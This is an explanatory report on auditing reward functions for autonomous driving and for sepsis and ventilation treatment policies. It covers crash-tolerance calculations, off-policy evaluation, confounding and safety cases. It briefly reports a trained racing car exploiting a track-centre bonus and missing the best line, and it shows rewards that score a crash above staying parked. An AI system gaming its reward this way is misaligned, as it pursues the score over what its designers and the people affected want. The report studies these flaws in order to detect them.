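| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 rewards include shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail has a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | A clearly worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 fail |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked even at a crash rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 fail |
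| 4. Loopholes | The trained car repeats a bad behaviour because it earns reward | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that people care about | 10 of 10 fail |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the trained car drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
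| 8. Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the stopping conditions | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first five checks shows a definite fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. Anyone can recompute the results of the second and third checks, but the fifth depends on a list of eight attributes, including fuel use and passenger experience, that Knox and colleagues assumed to be complete. They call that exercise highly subjective.

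Shaping was the most common fault that could be found without calculation. One reward deducted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Another, for a racing game, gave points for staying near the centre of the track. Its designers reported that the car then missed the best racing line. This is the mild loophole in the table.

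For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for driving around a roundabout gives up to 5 points per tenth of a second and deducts 10 for a collision, so a crash cancels out about a fifth of a second of good driving. On a 125 m route, the car that crashes halfway collects 601.5 points and the parked car loses 50. Seven rewards failed the check by scoring the crashing car above the parked one. One of them was for the racing game, which should not be judged by the standards of real roads. The tenth reward was excluded because its task did not allow collisions.

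Reward terms that look sensible can also rank drives wrongly. For example, a reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average score to a taxi service that drops every passenger halfway and to one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service for their own commutes.

### From a reward to a crash rate

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still penalise it far too little. The third check measures the penalty by finding an indifference point, the probability of success at which a risky choice and a safe one have the same expected score. The calculation has four steps:

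1. Choose a safe default, a successful drive and a failed drive. Knox and colleagues used a parked car, a completed trip and a crash halfway.
2. Add up the rewards for each to get its total, G.
3. Find the probability p that satisfies G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).
4. Convert p into kilometres per crash by multiplying the length of the trip by p / (1 − p) + 0.5. The fraction is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in one.

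The preprint, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), gives the working for each reward. A 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for turning at a junction deducts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. With a turn of 20 m that takes 4 seconds and a time limit of 20 seconds, the totals are:

- **Parked:** 100 steps at −0.01, or −1
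- **Success:** 20 steps at −0.01, plus 1, or 0.8
- **Crash:** 10 steps at −0.01, minus 10, or −10.1

Solving −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) for p, the probability of completing the turn without a crash, gives 9.1 / 10.9, or 0.835. Under this reward, turning scores better than waiting if the car crashes on fewer than about one turn in six. At that threshold, the car completes 5.06 turns, or 0.11 km, per crash.

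The only other reward that passed the second check came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for driving through crowds. Its indifference point is 1.02 km per crash. (The printed total for its crash, −515.71, leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, which does lead to 1.02 km.)

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with human crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which gives 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles for drivers aged 16–17 and 315 for those aged 50–59. For a drunk teenager they multiplied the first rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk from a separate study. In kilometres:

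| Reward or driver | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues' reward | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive's reward | 1.02 |
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 | about 3,000 |
| Driver aged 16–17 | about 112,000 |
| Driver aged 50–59 | about 511,000 |

Under all nine rewards, a car that crashes as often as a drunk 16-year-old still scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues say that even the strictest reward favors driving when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, but based on their own sources, the figure is closer to 3,000.

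The size of the gap matters more than the precise distances. If a car met one of Isele's junctions every kilometre, the indifference point would rise from 0.11 km to about 6 km. The result also depends on how long the parked car has to wait. The same reward came with a 60-second limit for junctions with a blocked view. That limit lowers the parked total to −3 and raises the tolerable crash rate from one turn in six to about one in three, even though the collision penalty is unchanged.

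### Values or training aids?

The designers of these rewards could object that they never meant the penalties to measure how bad a crash is. A car that has just begun to learn crashes constantly. With a realistic penalty, it may learn to stay still, because its current policy is in fact too dangerous to use. To make Isele's reward as strict as the drunk teenager's crash rate, the penalty for a collision would have to be about 273,000 instead of 10, and a car that loses 273,000 points on most of its early attempts has little incentive to keep trying for a gain of 1.

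Knox and colleagues answer that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car drives. A collision penalty that suits a policy early in training is too low for a competent one, so no fixed penalty works for both. They suggest specifying a true reward with an acceptable risk tolerance and treating the leniency as temporary shaping. The collision penalty would start low and rise to its true value as the policy improves. Starting with a policy that already drives tolerably would also reduce the need for leniency.

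The answer is convincing about what designers should write down, but less so about whether the method works, because Knox and colleagues leave an experimental demonstration to future work. Still, a designer who says a reward is only a training aid should be able to provide the true reward it serves, and none of the eight shaped rewards studied in detail came with one. Without the true reward, an assessor has no stated requirement to verify the trained car against.

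Tuning is another concern, because designers who adjust a reward until a test run looks good have fitted it to one algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that the final car usually trains for longer than the test runs did, and they found no research on the consequences.

### The hand-set cost in TreeIRL

The training objection has less force when a planner uses its objective while it drives. TreeIRL's tree search does this, and Tomov and colleagues print its weights, so the same audit is possible on a planner that drove in Las Vegas in 2025. The search adds up a cost for every half-second step and looks for plans that keep the total low. The main terms are:

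- **Speed:** 0.1 for every m/s above or below the limit, with a bonus of 0.2 for staying within 0.5 m/s of it
- **Comfort:** 0.2 times the square of the acceleration, plus 0.05 times the square of the jerk
- **Collision:** 10 times the square of the closing speed, for each step in which the car overlaps the one ahead
- **Clearance:** 10 times the square of the shortfall, in metres, when the gap is less than 2 m

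Suppose the speed limit is 15 m/s (54 km/h). A car that stands still is penalized 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 units per step, or 24 over the 16 steps of the 8-second horizon. A car that drives steadily at the limit earns the bonus at every step, for a total penalty of −3.2. Standing still is therefore 27.2 units worse.

One step of overlap at a closing speed of 10 m/s incurs a penalty of 10 × 10² = 1,000 units. If driving carries a probability q of such a collision, the two choices have the same expected penalty when 1,000q = 27.2, or q = 2.7 per cent. At the speed limit the car covers 120 m in 8 seconds, so by Knox and colleagues' conversion the indifference point is about 4.4 km per crash. This is somewhat stricter than LeTS-Drive's reward but still about 700 times as lenient as the rate for the drunk teenager.

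The result changes a good deal with the closing speed and with how long the overlap lasts:

| Closing speed | Cost of one step of overlap | Crash probability at indifference, one step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 40 | 68% | 17% |
| 5 m/s | 250 | 11% | 2.7% |
| 10 m/s | 1,000 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 15 m/s | 2,250 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Below about 1.65 m/s (6 km/h), a single step of overlap incurs a smaller penalty than standing still for 8 seconds, so on these terms alone a guaranteed bump would score better than waiting. The clearance term makes that less likely by adding a penalty of up to 40 units per step as the gap closes, and braking and accelerating add penalties too. The planner discounts later steps by 1 per cent each, but this only changes the 2.7 per cent to between 2.5 and 2.9 per cent, depending on when the collision happens.

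The search uses a single forecast for each vehicle and adds a penalty of hundreds of units only if a plan overlaps another car in that forecast. It doesn't use probabilities, so a cut-in that is 10 per cent likely has no effect on the penalty. This means the calculation doesn't show that the car in Las Vegas accepted a 2.7 per cent chance of a crash. The calculation would begin to matter if engineers gave the search several possible forecasts and kept the old weights.

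Tomov and colleagues trained their learned policy on the same cost in simulated traffic with sudden cut-ins, so the weights did have to balance risk against progress. The policy was overcautious, but an assessor who had read only the weights would probably have predicted a reckless one.

The formula may also contain a misprint. Two further terms should reward the car for stopping close behind another vehicle or a stop line, but as printed they add 1.5 units of penalty per step at this speed limit, doubling the penalty for standing there. With the sign reversed, they would exactly cancel the speed penalty for a car that has stopped in the right place, which is probably what the engineers intended. An assessor would have to check the code to be sure, but could tell from the published formula what to look for.

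### Probing a score that nobody can read

An assessor can't audit TreeIRL's learned scorer by reading it, because the neural network contains no collision weight to compare with a speed weight.

Running the network on a crash and a parked car would not give a meaningful indifference point either. The calculation needs score differences that reflect how much better one outcome is than another, but the scorer learns only to rank the plans within a scene. Adding 100 to every score in a scene leaves the choice unchanged, so the score of a parked car in one scene can't be compared with the score of a crash in another. Within a scene, a large difference means that experts rarely drove like the lower-scoring plan, which is little evidence of the chance of a crash they would accept.

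The ranking is still informative, and the preference-order check needs only the ranking. Knox and colleagues point out that nearly all their checks can partly evaluate a learned reward, because they don't depend on how the reward was obtained. The exception is the check for trial-and-error design, although learned rewards can overfit in a similar way. The researchers consider blind trust in a learned reward unacceptable in driving, but they see no obvious way to evaluate one fully without already knowing the true objective.

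For loopholes, they recommend taking a trajectory with a bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove the behaviour, and comparing the two scores. An assessor could probe TreeIRL's scorer in the same way:

1. Take a recorded scene in which the car ahead brakes for a junction.
2. Construct one plan that stops 4 m behind it and a second that is identical until the last moments, when it runs into the other car.
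3. Run the scorer on both and record whether the safe plan ranks higher.
4. Repeat with smaller differences, such as gaps of 3 m and 1 m, and across thousands of scenes.

The assessor could also look for trade-offs without using probabilities. The assessor would take two plans that brake equally hard and gradually increase the braking in the one with the larger gap until the reward ranks it below the other. The extra braking at that point shows how much a metre of clearance is worth in that scene. Engineers could compare that amount with what passengers and safety drivers consider reasonable.

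Such tests can find faults but can't rule them out, because the scorer may fail in an untested scene. The constructed plans also have to resemble ones that the search could produce. A plan far outside the training data may receive an arbitrary score, but this does no harm if the search never produces such a plan. The pairs must be clear enough for people to agree on the answer, so the tests leave out many of the subtle choices that made engineers want a learned score.

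The checks take a lot of work to apply, even to hand-written rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Knox and colleagues' eight checks as the only framework for validating a driving reward. It says that verifying by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour is impractical because driving is so complex. It recommends automatic validation and suggests starting with software that generates critical traffic scenarios. The same software could supply scenes for testing a learned reward.

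Many teams still judge a reward by training a car with it. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compares several versions of a reward that includes a risk term. At one traffic density, the simulated collision rate is 42.5 per cent with one version and 35.5 per cent with another. Such a comparison shows which reward produces better driving, but not how many of the remaining collisions come from the reward and how many from incomplete learning, a problem that Knox and colleagues had already found in the publications they audited.

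*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) examines the reward before training starts. It writes the reward as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and combines it with a model of the vehicle. A program called UPPAAL searches the combined model for violations of stated properties. One property is that gains elsewhere can never make up for a loss of safety reward. Violating this property let seven of the nine audited rewards score a crash above a parked car. When UPPAAL finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it, so the designer can correct the reward before training. The method needs a reward that can be written as a small set of states and rules, so it would work on a formula like the cost in TreeIRL's search only after simplification, and would not work on the neural scorer.

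## The AI Clinician: a safety argument for sepsis dosing

A driving reward has to balance crash risk against progress and comfort. In intensive care the objective can be much simpler, because the most important outcome is whether the patient survives. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used such an objective in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, for a program that recommends drug doses. They wrote the reward by hand, and a doctor decides whether to follow each recommendation. Most of the difficulty in showing that the program is safe comes from the hospital records it learned from. An objective inferred from doctors' decisions would depend on the same kind of records.

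In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors give fluids through a vein to fill the circulation and vasopressors to narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes how doctors traditionally aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, start with at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and add vasopressors if the pressure stays low. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood, but excess fluid builds up in the tissues, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors.

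### States, doses and a reward for survival

Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 from 128 other American hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps. The model has three main parts:

- **States:** A clustering program grouped the patients' measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, into 750 states.
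- **Actions:** Each drug has five dose levels, including none, which makes 25 combinations.
- **Reward:** The program receives 100 points at the end if the patient survives for 90 days and loses 100 if the patient dies. It receives nothing in between, and each step of delay reduces the value of the final reward by 1 per cent.

The program counts how often each combination of doses led from one state to another and ignores transitions that occurred fewer than five times. It then computes the policy with the highest expected reward. This policy would have given less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. In the test hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the AI Clinician would have raised this to 30 per cent.

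The reward is simple and hard to object to, but it does little to determine the doses, which also depend on how the program groups patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis policy with 100 states. They then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points, using the same data and reward. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26 per cent of the time. Three of the AI Clinician's creators were among these researchers.

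### Judging a policy from old records

Nobody could try the new policy on patients just to see whether it worked, so Komorowski and colleagues used off-policy evaluation, which estimates from records of past decisions how a different policy would have performed. The usual method gives each patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy gives this dose / probability that the doctors give it)

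The new policy's estimated value is an average of the patients' rewards, weighted heavily toward patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice.

Suppose 16 patients each need two decisions. For each decision, the doctors choose more vasopressor a quarter of the time and more fluid otherwise. The new policy chooses more vasopressor 99 per cent of the time. Each vasopressor decision the doctors made multiplies a patient's importance weight by 0.99 / 0.25 = 3.96, and each fluid decision multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.75 = 0.013.

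| Treatment received | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor twice | 1 | 15.7 | 98% |
| One of each | 6 | 0.053 | 2% |
| Fluid twice | 9 | 0.0002 | 0.01% |

If the six patients in the middle row survive, the estimate is close to +100 when the first patient survives and about −96 when that patient dies, so one patient's outcome determines whether the policy looks very good or very bad.

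The problem grows with every decision. The average Boston record had about 14 steps. If doctors agreed with the program half the time, independently at each step, one patient in 16,384 would match at every step, or about one in the whole Boston dataset. Komorowski and colleagues let the evaluated policy deviate from the program's advice 1 per cent of the time, as in the example, so that patients who didn't match at every step kept some weight.

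Statisticians use the effective sample size to measure how much uneven weights reduce the usable data. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, and it equals 1.04 for the 16 patients above. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients for one policy. That is 0.21 per cent of the patients, and a common rule of thumb is at least 10 per cent. The largest weight was nearly a quadrillion.

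Gottesman and colleagues tested four modern estimators on a sepsis policy. Two gave values far outside the possible range of −100 to 100. One of the two steadier estimators made the learned policy look better than the doctors, but it relied partly on an optimistic model of the patients. The advantage disappeared with the estimator that used no such model.

They also convert estimated values into death rates to check whether the results are believable, and the same check works for the 2018 result. With a discount of 1 per cent per step over 14 steps, a policy's value is roughly 0.87 × (100 − 200 × death rate). In the test hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The doctors' figure implies that about 17 per cent of patients died, close to the 16.4 per cent in the records. The AI Clinician's figure implies a death rate of between 1 and 2 per cent,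 which would mean preventing about nine in ten sepsis deaths. A change in the dosing of two drugs is unlikely to achieve that. Imperial later estimated a relative reduction of 10 per cent.

### Hidden confounding and rare treatments

A larger sample would make the estimate less variable, but not necessarily correct. Doctors act on information that the records leave out, such as how a patient looks or what the family has said. If those factors also affect survival, they confound the comparison.

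Suppose 100 frail and 100 robust patients look identical in the records. Of the frail patients, 40 per cent die whatever dose they get, and of the robust ones, 10 per cent. Doctors can tell them apart and give the high dose to 80 of the frail patients and 20 of the robust ones:

| Dose | Frail patients | Robust patients | Deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 34 |
| Low | 20 | 80 | 16 |

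Off-policy evaluation would estimate that giving everyone the low dose cuts the death rate from 25 to 16 per cent, even though the dose makes no difference. Komorowski and colleagues' other main finding was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the program's advice. This finding has the same weakness, because a patient whose doctors departed widely from the usual dose may well have been unusually ill.

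Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder. They recommend asking clinicians whether the states leave out anything important. This is easier for clinicians to judge when the states are readable, as DriveIRL's named inputs are.

Rare treatments cause a different error. Policies learned from the same sepsis data tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records contained almost no such patients who went untreated, so the program rated the untried option above one with known bad results. Survival was the right objective to reward, but maximising that reward on these data still led to advice that made no clinical sense.

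### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In early 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician on several of these points. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

The most damaging criticism was that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the estimator then counts only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician can't benefit from this bias because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician isn't simply following the no-drug policy. But they also concede that the estimator can give a policy a higher score for selecting healthier patients. A different set of doses could still select them in some less obvious way.

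The response to concerns about rare treatments was stronger. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended doses more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, the advice rests on choices that doctors made at most 5 per cent of the time.

They accept that four-hour steps are coarse, and that their analysis of which measurements influence the advice explains the policy in general, not the advice for an individual patient. They write that the system is "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device.

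Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to include short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues argue that survival is what matters to patients, and cite trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but reduced survival. Their case for survival as the goal is strong, but a reward given only once, at the end, makes it hard to learn or test whether any single dose was right.

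Many later systems therefore also reward short-term improvements, and their designers must decide how much these count. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this decision by training 69,120 models to set ventilators for Covid-19 patients, using six different weightings of short-term breathing measures against final outcomes. In the first evaluation, 17,182 policies performed well. When rescored with the other weightings, 44 per cent of these performed poorly. A policy can therefore look good only because its designers judged it by the same weighting they used to train it.

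### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Kalimouttou and colleagues (JAMA, 2025) addressed a narrower question in the more recent Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock study (OVISS). Their program recommends when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first one. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) uses OVISS as a worked example of how clinicians should read such studies.

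OVISS included more than 14,000 patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues validated the model on three outside datasets. They estimated that following its advice would multiply the odds of death by 0.81 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40 per cent of patients would otherwise die, following the advice would reduce that to about 35 per cent. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a smaller effect, a relative risk of 0.95, which would reduce it to 38 per cent, and their confidence interval includes no effect. The difference might be due to better timing, since the trials didn't start the drug when the model would have, or to confounding.

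Murray and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, which means that a hidden confounder that raised both the chance of receiving vasopressin and the risk of death by 46 per cent could account for the whole estimated benefit. The data left out several possible confounders, including which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Murray and colleagues also think the simple rules OVISS used for comparison were too weak. One of them started vasopressin 12 hours after the onset of shock, although current evidence favours starting earlier.

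The OVISS reward deducts 20 points for a death and adds 1 each time the norepinephrine dose falls. Murray and colleagues warn that the small rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for death. On these two terms alone, and ignoring the discount, a patient who dies after 21 dose reductions scores higher (+1) than a patient who survives with no reductions (0). Knox and colleagues found the same fault in most driving rewards with their preference-order check. A sensitivity analysis in OVISS gave all the components equal weight, which made mortality count for even less. Murray and colleagues recommend a version in which the small rewards can never outweigh the penalty for death.

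### Four hazards and a 30-point penalty

An assessor can also ask how often a policy recommends something that doctors recognise as dangerous, which doesn't require estimating survival. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. The team included several of its creators and safety engineers from the University of York. Using expert opinion and earlier research, they defined four hazards, covering too little and too much of each drug, and counted how often doctors had entered them:

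| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | The maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure, which suggests too little fluid in the circulation | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
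| Mean pressure of 75 or more, high central venous pressure and over 10 L of accumulated fluid | The maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Doctors made at least one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, or about 7 per cent fewer. Its rate was significantly lower than the doctors' for three hazards, but the difference for the hazard listed third in the table was not significant. The statistical test treats decisions as independent, although many came from the same patient, so it probably overstates the certainty.

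Festor and colleagues then changed the reward by deducting 30 points whenever a decision in the training data met one of the definitions. They found by trial and error that this was the smallest deduction that altered the policy. The retrained AI Clinician made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors and about 6 per cent fewer than the original.

The penalty can be checked in the same way as a driving reward. Survival and death are 200 points apart on the 2018 scale. If the retrained model kept that scale, each hazardous decision subtracts 30 points, equivalent to a 15-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. Seven subtract 210 points, so, ignoring the discount, a patient who dies without any hazardous decisions would score higher than one who survives after seven. The penalty made the system's advice somewhat safer by the team's definitions, but it introduced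 the same kind of fault as the small rewards in OVISS.

The penalty also left most of the hazardous recommendations in place. It only lowers an action's value, so the program will still recommend the action if the expected benefit is large enough. The clustering may also contribute, because a patient at 54 mmHg and one at 56 can fall into the same state and get the same advice. A safety filter that checked each patient's actual blood pressure could remove every recommendation that met the definitions. Roggeveen and colleagues used this kind of restriction to limit their ventilator program to moving each setting one step at a time.

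A strict filter would need better definitions of unsafe decisions, however. Doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of cases, which may mean that care was seriously deficient or that the definition is too broad. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other respects, so their doctors may have tolerated the low pressure deliberately. Some patients were probably near the end of life, despite efforts to exclude them. Doctors can also keep blood pressure high intentionally, for example after certain brain haemorrhages. The team did not test whether patients fared worse after the decisions it called unsafe. Verification can show that the new policy makes fewer of these decisions, but validation is needed to show that they are the right ones to avoid.

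These doubts would matter even more for a learned reward, because an algorithm that inferred the objective from the doctors' choices would treat all 15,630 of those decisions as evidence of what good doctors want.

Festor and colleagues also report that the safety changes barely reduced performance, from an estimated value of 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. On the original scale, 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died, but only about a fifth did, and 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. The comparison is too unreliable to show that the safety changes had little effect on performance.

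### The AMLAS argument, stage by stage

Festor and colleagues organised this work with AMLAS, the method from the University of York for building a safety case around a machine-learning component. Each of its six stages needs evidence of its own:

| Stage | What the developers have to show | Evidence for the AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What the system is for, where it will work and which hazards it could contribute to | An adviser to intensive-care doctors, with four hazards |
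| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements that address those hazards | Thresholds for blood pressure, fluid and dose |
| 3. Data management | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Left to the 2018 publication |
| 4. Model learning | A model developed to meet the requirements | Retraining with the 30-point penalty |
| 5. Verification | Evidence that the model meets the requirements on data kept apart from development | Counts of hazardous recommendations, but on the training data |
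| 6. Deployment | Safe behaviour once the model is part of the wider system | Left for later work |

The reward formally enters at the fourth stage, as one of the developers' training choices, but for a system like this one it also affects other stages. The requirements at the second stage must be independent of the reward so that developers can check the reward against them. The four hazards work well for this because anyone can count violations without knowing the reward. At the fifth stage, an estimated policy value is weaker evidence because it uses the reward to measure success. If the reward is learned, the third stage also matters more because the data then determine the objective.

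The 2025 adaptation of AMLAS to reinforcement learning, described earlier, also warns that a reward can influence which data a system collects. The AI Clinician avoids this at first because it learns from existing records. Once doctors begin to follow its advice, new records will partly reflect its own policy, and retraining on them would create a loop in which the reward influences the data the system learns from.

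The sixth stage depends on how doctors respond to bad advice. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, researchers observed 40 doctors in a realistic intensive-care simulation to find out what led them to trust or question the system. The researchers concluded that clinical teams would reject most unsafe recommendations. This is reassuring if the system only advises doctors, but it would offer no protection if the system gave the drugs itself.

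### At the bedside

Two studies were meant to take the AI Clinician into hospitals. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* received ethical approval in January 2022. The study runs the program on data from current patients in two National Health Service trusts in "shadow mode", where off-duty doctors assess the advice and the doctors treating the patients don't see it. The registry entry, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a target of only 15 patients and lists the study as enrolling.

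Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, a study that would run the program in real time beside patients in four intensive-care units. Senior doctors would record whether each suggested dose seemed too high, too low or appropriate, whether it changed their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. The study would also measure delays, crashes and missing data. With 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, it could show whether the system is usable but not whether it saves lives. It is meant to prepare for a large randomised trial.

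Imperial College London planned to run XP2 from February to June 2023. A 2026 copy of the registry entry still lists it as not yet enrolling, but the entry was last updated in February 2023 and may be out of date. No XP2 results and no randomised trial of the AI Clinician appear to have been published by October 2026.

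## Learning the goal of treatment from intensive-care records

The AI Clinician's designers chose survival as the goal, but survival gives a program little guidance on questions such as how to weigh another day on a ventilator against the risk of removing the breathing tube too soon. Doctors routinely make such trade-offs without writing down any weights, and hospital databases hold many thousands of their decisions. Some researchers have therefore tried to learn the goal of treatment from these records, using either what doctors did or what they wrote afterwards.

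### Seven weights for ventilation and sedation

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, tried to infer how doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator and how much sedative to give until then. They used 707 admissions from the Boston database also used to train the AI Clinician, and kept 141 for testing. They left out patients who died, so the program learned only from survivors' treatment. Every ten minutes, it chooses whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of the sedative propofol to give.

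Yu and colleagues wrote the terms of the reward by hand, following another hospital's guidelines, and learned only the weights:

| Term | What it counts | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within their normal ranges | 0.26 |
| C2 | Penalty for a sudden change of more than 20% in any of these | 0.06 |
| C3 | Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
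| C4 | Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| C5 | Penalty for each oxygen criterion the patient fails while off it | 0.08 |
| C6 | Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C7 | Penalty for putting the patient back on | 0.02 |

Their first algorithm tried to match the doctors' average total for each term, but it never settled on an answer. They blamed terms that depend on the length of stay and the number of intubations, which vary with bed shortages and doctors' personal habits as well as with medical need. They then switched to Bayesian IRL, which uses the Boltzmann model to find weights that make the recorded decisions probable. They compared the resulting policy with four others, using equal weights and three random sets:

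| Weights | C4 | C6 | Agreement with doctors on ventilation | On sedative | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random 3 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

Agreement above 99 per cent on ventilation is easy to reach. The test set has over 1,000 steps per admission, so for a patient who came off the ventilator once, a rule that always kept the current ventilation status would match the doctors' decisions at 99.9 per cent of steps.

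Equal weights did almost as well as the learned ones, although they put half as much weight on C6 and seven times as much on C7. The records therefore provide little evidence about which set is closer to what doctors want. They provide even less for sedation, where one random set matched the doctors as well as the learned weights did. This is probably because the reward has no term for pain, wakefulness or the amount of sedative, so the weights can affect the dose only through vital signs and ventilation.

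Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. But their printed formula adds the ventilation term, C6, to the reward instead of subtracting it, which rewards keeping a patient on the ventilator. This could be a misprint, but the results fit the printed version better. If C6 were a penalty, the learned weights would penalise ventilation more than any other set, and the resulting policy should take patients off soonest. Yet that policy matches the doctors' decisions almost perfectly. Under the printed formula, all three random sets of weights give more reward for a step off the ventilator than for a step on it, and their policies match the doctors' decisions less than half the time. Five policies are too few to settle the question, but if the printed sign is right, the learned reward favours ventilation, the opposite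 of what the paper reports. A reviewer can notice this only because the objective has seven named weights.

The policy also matched the doctors' sedative doses 63.4 per cent of the time for patients who needed intubating more than once, but only 44.5 per cent of the time for those whose treatment went well the first time. Yu and colleagues had classed the second group's treatment as examples of expert care.

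### Small trees and a sepsis reward

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) learns some of the reward's terms from data, as well as the weights. Yu and Huang used small decision trees to find which measurements mattered most for mortality among 14,012 sepsis patients. This identified the oxygen pressure in the blood and the prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. They combined these with four indicators from sepsis guidelines: two organ-failure scores, blood pressure, and lactate, which often rises when tissues lack oxygen. The reward is a weighted sum of the hourly changes in the indicators, with weights set by IRL.

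The trees identify measurements associated with death, but doctors may not value these measurements for their own sake, and improving them may not save patients. Komorowski and colleagues defended their own reward by citing trials in which improving such measurements did not save patients.

Yu and Huang judged each policy by estimating its value from the records and converting that into a death rate, using a curve that relates value to mortality in past patients. They tried seven combinations of indicators. With blood pressure and lactate alone, estimated mortality was 17.2 per cent, worse than the doctors' 14.5 per cent. Adding the two measurements from the trees cut the estimate to 11.3 per cent. That is the best of seven results, and nobody tested the policies on patients. The policies also had different rewards, which makes their estimated values hard to compare.

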